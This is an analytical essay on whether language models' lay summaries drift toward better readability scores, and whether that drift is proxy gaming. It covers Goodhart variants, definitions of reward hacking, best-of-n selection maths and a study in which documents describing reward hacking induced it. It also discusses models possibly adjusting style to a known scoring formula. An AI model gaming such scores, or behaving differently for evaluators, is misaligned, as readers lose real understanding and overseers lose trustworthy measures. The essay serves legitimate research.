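Suppose LaySummX's sentences average 20 words, and its model drifts to 15-word sentences without changing any words or explaining any more terms. FKGL falls by almost two grades, Coleman-Liau by half a grade and Dale-Chall by a quarter. If the other metrics stay the same, the overall score rises from 0.59 to 0.63, and LaySummX moves from eighth place to sixth. It also replaces CUTN_Bio as the system with the best FKGL.

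Drift can also make a system look better than human writers. The human lay summaries from PLOS and eLife that Cachola and colleagues scored had an average FKGL of about 13.7, weighting the two collections equally. If the competition's human summaries were similar, 12 of the 16 rows on the leaderboard had a better FKGL than those summaries, including the three rows that match Team XSZ's systems.

The relevance group works against this, because it rewards similarity to the human summaries. A Llama 3 model that the organisers fine-tuned on those summaries came second, with an FKGL of 12.20. CUTN_Bio only prompted a Llama 3 model of the same size and got 10.52, but lost far more on relevance than it gained on readability. However, relevance is a flawed safeguard, because a system that writes well for the public may lose points for differing from the human summaries. Many of those summaries come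 from PLOS, and Cachola and colleagues found PLOS summaries hardly easier to read than abstracts.

Factuality scores limit drift differently, by penalising unsupported claims. They do much less to prevent omissions, and they favour copying. Another team, RainCityNLP, found that summaries made of sentences copied from the article scored best on factuality. MetinOZU experimented with inserting important sentences from the article, which may help explain its high factuality and poor readability.

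The leaderboard does not show how much of the simplification was unprompted, because drift and deliberate simplification earn the same points. The winning team put FKGL targets in its instructions to the model, so its good score came partly from those instructions. CUTN_Bio also set out to produce simplified summaries. The organisers would need to collect every team's prompts to tell how much was drift.

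BioLaySumm does not seem to have run in 2026. That year's workshop call, *BioNLP Workshop and Shared Tasks @ ACL 2026* (posted by Elgaar, 2026), lists four other competitions, and *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (September 2026) mentions editions only from 2023 to 2025.

In a different competition, the 2026 SimpleText track, one team targeted a metric without any training. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes a system in which GPT-4o-mini wrote five simplifications of each text, and a stand-in for SARI was used to choose between them. The team prompted the model to replace jargon with everyday words, keep the original sentence structure, and avoid explaining or expanding anything. This probably helps with SARI, which rewards a close match to the human version, but it leaves terms with no everyday equivalent, such as "placebo",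 unexplained.

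## Why would a model drift unprompted, and is that proxy gaming?

Some systems score well on readability because developers trained them on readability scores, but there is no sign that OpenAI trained GPT-4 that way. Its lay summaries still score as easier to read than human ones, perhaps because it imitated existing lay writing or picked up published advice on plain language. Human raters may also have favoured easy-looking answers during its training, or developers may have chosen models and prompts by their readability scores. Imitation and advice fit the evidence best, although no experiment has separated the four causes. If either is the cause, the drift is not proxy gaming in the usual technical sense, even where it leaves readers worse off.

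### Imitation of lay writing

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text, so it may write shorter sentences after the words "lay summary" because people do. The clearest demonstration comes from BART, the older model that Guo's team also used. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Goldsack and colleagues (2024) trained one version with a label marking the wanted text as an abstract or a lay summary, and another without the label. They also prompted GPT-3.5, without training it. The table gives the average FKGL of the lay summaries.

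| Model | PLOS articles | eLife articles |
|---|---|---|
| BART, no label | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| BART, with label | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt with examples | 13.3 | 13.7 |

The label made BART's eLife summaries two grades easier to read but left its PLOS summaries at the same grade level. We would expect this if BART were imitating the summaries it was trained on, because eLife's editors write easy digests, while PLOS lay summaries score about the same as abstracts. Neither version of BART was trained with a readability score.

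GPT-3.5, by contrast, wrote at about grade 13 for both journals, even though the prompt described PLOS readers as having some familiarity with the technical content and eLife readers as having none. Adding examples did not bring it closer to eLife's level. Compared with the journals' own summaries, that default level would look like drift towards easier text at PLOS and harder text at eLife.

If GPT-4 also imitates, it may be imitating health websites and science news, which are far more common than researchers' summaries, but OpenAI has not published the model's training data. It is probably not imitating researchers, since its summaries score as easier to read than theirs.

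One way to isolate imitation is to train copies of one model on the same articles, giving some copies lay summaries written by researchers and others summaries written by professional editors, and then give every copy the same prompt. Each copy should write at about the reading level of the summaries it was trained on. For a large chatbot, researchers could give the base model, which has only learned to predict text, an article followed by the heading "Lay summary" and let it continue. If the drift already appears there, later training is not needed to explain it.

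### Advice about plain language

Training data also contains instructions for writing plainly, such as Cochrane's guidance and journals' advice to authors. A model might learn from these instructions that lay summaries have short sentences, whether or not real ones do.

This would explain why a model writes more simply than researchers given the same instructions. People often neglect the advice, as the British health research summaries showed, so a model that followed it instead of imitating those summaries would drift away from them.

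In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One described a fictional world in which Claude often exploits flaws in its rewards, and the other described a world in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. The researchers then continued training several models on one set or the other.

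| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents describing it as common | After documents describing it as absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest of a series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

One smaller model showed no increase, and the effects became much weaker after realistic further training. The researchers had also used a lot of text, about 92 million tokens (words or parts of words) in one set and 150 million in the other, while plain-language advice is a much smaller part of ordinary training data. But developers have a reason to remove cheating in later training and no obvious reason to remove short sentences.

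The same method would test the advice explanation. One set of documents would describe good lay summaries as having short sentences, and the other as explaining every technical term, however long the sentences become. The documents themselves would need the same sentence length and vocabulary in both sets, so that the models could not learn the difference by imitation. If the two models then wrote different lay summaries from the same neutral prompt, advice would be enough to cause drift.

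### Preference training

Developers usually train chatbots further on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This could favour text that looks easy to read, because a rater can see short sentences at a glance but needs to know the subject to notice a missing caveat.

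The evidence on reward models mostly suggests the opposite. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon. To make the comparison fair, they had a language model rewrite both answers in each pair. They then compared the reward models' choices with people's on 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs about jargon and more than half of those about vagueness. They chose the jargon-filled and vague answers much more often than people did. A slight preference for jargon in the training data may have contributed. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

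A reward for jargon would make lay summaries harder to read, but biases towards lists and vagueness could improve their readability scores. When only one answer in the sample contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and formulas may count each bullet point as a short sentence. The bias towards vagueness matters more for comprehension, because a vague phrase lets a model avoid a technical term without explaining it. Vague phrasing accounted for most of the information that GPT-4 lost when it simplified trial abstracts. These findings don't show what reward models do with lay summaries, because the jargon pairs contained answers to general questions from chatbot users and the vagueness pairs contained answers to questions about language technology.

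Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and asked for 500 more in the same style. The untuned Llama 3 models stayed fairly close to human style. The tuned Llama models and two versions of GPT-4o wrote denser prose with more abstract nouns. GPT-4o used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", 2.1 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often. Abstract nouns tend to be long and extra clauses lengthen sentences, so both would usually worsen a readability score.

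Other comparisons have found similar differences. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) describes ChatGPT's essays as denser and more reliant on nouns than human ones. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revising people's essays cut the number of pronouns by 40 to 60%, and by 31 to 56% even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models' paraphrases of scientific writing had more complex grammar and denser content than the originals, although the overall results were mixed.

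These findings rule out a general tendency to write easy text, so any cause of the drift must depend on the request to write for a lay reader. They also help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.1 answered patients' questions in short sentences full of long words. The models may have shortened their sentences for the patient but kept the long words of their usual style.

Tuning may also narrow a model's range. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer, tuned models use less varied grammar and vocabulary than people or older, untuned models do. That could explain why GPT-3.5 wrote at nearly the same grade level for two different audiences. But the untuned models in that comparison were also older, so tuning may not be the reason for the difference in variety.

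Researchers could isolate the effect of preference training by asking the same model for lay summaries at three stages: after it has learned to predict text, after it has learned from example answers, and after preference training. A change in the summaries at the last stage would suggest that preference training caused it. They could then give the reward model pairs of lay summaries with the same content, one with split sentences and the other with explained terms. If the reward model scored the split sentences higher but lay readers understood the explained terms better, preference training could be teaching chatbots to shorten sentences instead of explaining terms.

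Bharadwaj and colleagues also added training pairs in which the biased answer always lost, which reduced the reward models' disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8%. Adding pairs in which the answer with split sentences always lost would complete the experiment. If that reduced the drift, the reward model would be a cause.

### Choosing models and prompts by their scores

A developer can produce easier text without training a model, by trying several prompts or models and keeping the one with the best score. Kumar's team, for example, chose the prompts that gave the most readable discharge summaries. Guo and colleagues note that evaluations of machine-written lay summaries have relied heavily on readability scores and automatic simplification metrics.

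Choosing prompts this way probably does not explain the drift Guo and colleagues found, because they report using one template and one summary per abstract for each version of the prompt. Selection could still have happened inside OpenAI if its staff compared versions of GPT-4 by readability, but there is no public evidence that they did.

This cause is the easiest to test. A team would keep all its candidate prompts, pick one by FKGL and another at random, and compare the summaries they produce for new papers. The difference in readability scores would be the effect of selection, and a comprehension test would show whether readers benefited.

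### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect more precisely as optimization that causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four variants:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from lay summaries | Possible source |
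|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for whatever error raised it | A text scores well partly because it repeats a short acronym | Selection by score |
| Extremal | An extreme score lies outside the range where the relationship held | A reward-trained model adds "All rights reserved." | Preference training, or a readability reward |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Shorter sentences did not help Navy recruits understand | Advice, preference training or selection |
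| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | A team splits sentences to rise in a competition | Rankings by score |

Imitation is missing from the last column because copying a style does not involve choosing anything by its score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, so the team improves, but by less than you would expect from the players' height. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because everything may look fine until the optimization goes too far.

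The causal variant probably matters most for the drift, because short sentences can go with good understanding without causing it, as Duffy and U'Ren suspected. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained with it then writes longer answers that are no better. Plain-language advice can fail in the same way if a model learns to shorten sentences but not to explain terms.

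In the adversarial variant, the model itself might exploit the score. *Scaling Laws* describes the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies and warns that later models might manage them. Nothing in the lay summary studies suggests that a model was trying to manipulate readability scores.

### When is a reward hackable, and when has someone hacked it?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from the possibility of harm. They call a proxy and a target hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

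proxy(A) < proxy(B) and target(A) > target(B).

A policy here is a way of behaving, such as a way of writing summaries, and each side of an inequality is the average reward a policy earns. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. It earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

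FKGL easily meets this definition, since explaining the terms in the sepsis summary worsened its score. If the comprehension gap that Guo and colleagues found is real, GPT-4 and the human writers are another such pair.

Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, however. If a model can behave in any way, including at random, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target does. Calling FKGL hackable therefore means only that optimizing it could do harm, not that anyone has optimized it or that harm has followed.

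Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too strict and define hacking by its outcome. In their definition, a proxy must correlate positively with the target under the base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour before optimization. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the target than the base policy did. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow among human drivers. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise it in a simulator, the cars blocked the motorway entrances. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars waiting to enter could not move.

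FKGL may fail even the first condition, since its correlation with readers' ratings was too weak to distinguish from zero. Dale-Chall meets it more clearly. Whether training on a formula meets the second condition depends on the target. When Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for the easiest text, their model's summaries became less informative but hardly easier for readers. This is probably hacking if the target is a reader who understands the article, but if the target is ease of reading, it is a disappointing result and not hacking.

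There isn't enough evidence to tell whether GPT-4's unprompted drift meets the definition of hacking. Readers did worse with its summaries than with human ones, but the definition requires a comparison with the base policy. That should be an earlier version of GPT-4, and nobody tested its summaries on readers. If the drift came from imitation or advice, it is not hacking, since nothing optimized the score. It could count as hacking if it came from preference training or selection and readers also understood less than they did before that step.

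### What selection on a weak proxy buys

Suppose a developer has a model write *n* lay summaries of a paper and keeps the one with the best readability score. Let P be the score and T the target, here how easy readers find the text. Both are in standard deviations from their averages, with higher values better. If P and T are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

T = rP + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is everything about ease that the score misses. E averages zero and is independent of P, so choosing by P does not change its average. The expected gain is therefore

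expected T = r × (expected maximum of P among n summaries).

The expected maximum of 16 values from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by each measure's correlation gives a gain of 0.28 standard deviations for FKGL (0.16 × 1.77) and 0.99 for the best LLM judge (0.56 × 1.77).

| Summaries to choose from | Gain in the score itself | Gain in ease, FKGL (0.16) | Dale-Chall (0.37) | Best LLM judge (0.56) |
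|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 1.81 |

If the developer chose among 16 summaries by FKGL, readers would find the chosen one easier than another random summary about 58% of the time. With the LLM judge, the figure would be about 77%. Using a better measure also helps far more than adding candidates, since a developer using FKGL would need more than a billion summaries to match the judge's result with 16.

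This calculation also shows why a sharp drop in correlation is not always harmful. FKGL's correlation with ease would be only about 0.06 among the best-scoring sixteenth of summaries, because their scores are so similar. This is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but those summaries would still be slightly easier on average than the rest.

The real gains may be smaller. The correlations come from summaries of different papers by different writers, but the developer is choosing among one model's summaries of one paper. Those summaries may differ so little that readers would barely notice a difference of a whole standard deviation. The correlations are also with perceived ease, not comprehension. If a score doesn't correlate with comprehension, using it to choose a summary won't improve comprehension, however many candidates there are.

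### Why stronger optimization can do worse

In the formula, more candidates never hurt. This depends on the assumption that P and T are jointly normal, which makes extreme errors in the score very rare. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens under other assumptions when someone picks the best-scoring of *n* answers and the score is the true quality plus an error:

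| Type of error | Quality of the chosen answer as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps improving |
| Laplace (large errors more common) | Levels off |
| Heavy-tailed (huge errors fairly common) | Rises, then returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but larger for bad answers | Can fall below that of a random answer |

When a score's errors are heavy-tailed, an extraordinary score is more likely to come from an unusually large error than from extraordinary quality. A few odd texts can then decide the outcome, because selection favors the top of the range. With 64 candidates, almost half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, if the errors are extreme enough, a higher score can even be associated with lower quality among the best-scoring options.

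FKGL cannot have heavy tails at the easy end, because it has a minimum. A text made entirely of one-syllable sentences, such as "Yes. No. Good.", scores 0.39 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −3.4, and no text can score lower. The last row of the table is the greater concern. A faithful summary has to name the disease, the treatment and the doubts about the result, which limits how low its grade can go. A summary that omits them can score much lower, as the overgeneralised inhaler example did at 4.2, so the best scores may belong mostly to bad summaries.

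Gui and colleagues found few such failures in practice. They tested learned reward models on existing sets of answers, including answers to maths, science and programming problems, and selecting answers by score clearly backfired only in programming. But a readability formula is probably easier to game, because its score, unlike a learned reward model's, doesn't depend on what the text means.

Training can push further than selection because it can make formerly rare texts common. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that even with this penalty, a model can receive an arbitrarily high reward while doing no better on the target than the original if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. The penalty stays small because the model needs to produce an extremely overrated text only occasionally.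 *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, under the paper's assumptions, choosing the best of *n* texts avoids the severe form of this problem. One reason is that selection can make any given text at most *n* times as likely as before.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. If the errors are also independent of quality, stronger optimization should keep helping. But they suspect that real errors are not independent, and those of readability formulas almost certainly aren't, since leaving out an explanation can improve the score while harming the reader.

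Moderately optimizing a proxy can still help. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one as the "true" reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. A well-chosen penalty limited how far the chatbot could exploit the same proxy, and the true reward rose to 16.9. Similarly, the reward-trained Gemma's summaries got easier to read before they collapsed into scraps of text.

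### Is the drift compliance or a substitute for explaining?

Models may write short sentences simply because the prompts that Guo and colleagues used asked for "plain language". A human writer who did the same would not be gaming anything. The drift also depends on the audience. Models' notes for experts scored as harder to read than notes written by people, which would be strange if models were optimizing for good scores everywhere. ChatGPT-4's prostate cancer summaries scored as easier to read, and experts did not rate them as less accurate.

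The main evidence that models have learned a substitute for explaining is the comprehension gap that Guo and colleagues found. We would expect this gap if a model shortens sentences because it has learned what text for lay readers looks like, but not what those readers need. One way it could learn to do this is through the reward models' bias towards vague answers.

Compliance is the better-supported explanation for now. It assumes only that the model followed the prompt, while the case for a substitute depends largely on one study whose questions may have favoured the human summaries. Gemini's simplified texts also show that a model can shorten sentences and explain terms in the same text, although Google had tuned that system to preserve content.

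An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities by using some source texts with short sentences full of unexplained terms and others with long sentences of familiar words. A model that responds to the reader's difficulty should explain terms in the first kind of text and split sentences in the second. A model that has learned a proxy such as sentence length would shorten sentences in both and leave the terms unexplained. Researchers would need to count the explanations, which the main studies of drift did not do.

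### What does "optimize" presuppose, and does intent matter?

Guo and colleagues suggest that models "may implicitly optimize" for readability, but optimizing involves more than getting a good score. Skalse and colleagues describe it as running a search process that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward. The search does not have to find the best possible policy, but there must be alternatives and something that favours the ones with better scores.

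A developer who uses FKGL to select among prompts is clearly optimizing for that score. Preference training optimizes the reward model's score, so it improves readability only if the reward model happens to score readable text higher. Imitation optimizes how well the model predicts human text. If that text has short sentences, the model will write them without any pressure towards readability. "Implicitly" could cover a bias in preference training that nobody noticed, but it should not cover imitation, because then every regularity in a model's writing would count as something it optimizes.

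Proxy gaming does not require intent. The definitions by Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. refer only to rewards and behaviour, so training could produce a model that games a score without representing the score or wanting to improve it. Of the four Goodhart variants, only the adversarial one requires an agent with its own goal.

Whether a model is trying to score well would matter for predicting what it does next. A model that writes short sentences out of habit should write much the same way whoever evaluates the text, but one that is trying to score well might change its style when it learns which formula the evaluators use, splitting sentences for FKGL and choosing familiar words for Dale-Chall. Models can know enough to do this, since some of the LLM judges tried to calculate FKGL unasked. Researchers could test for it by mentioning the formula in passing, without asking for a good score,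 and checking whether the summaries change to suit it.
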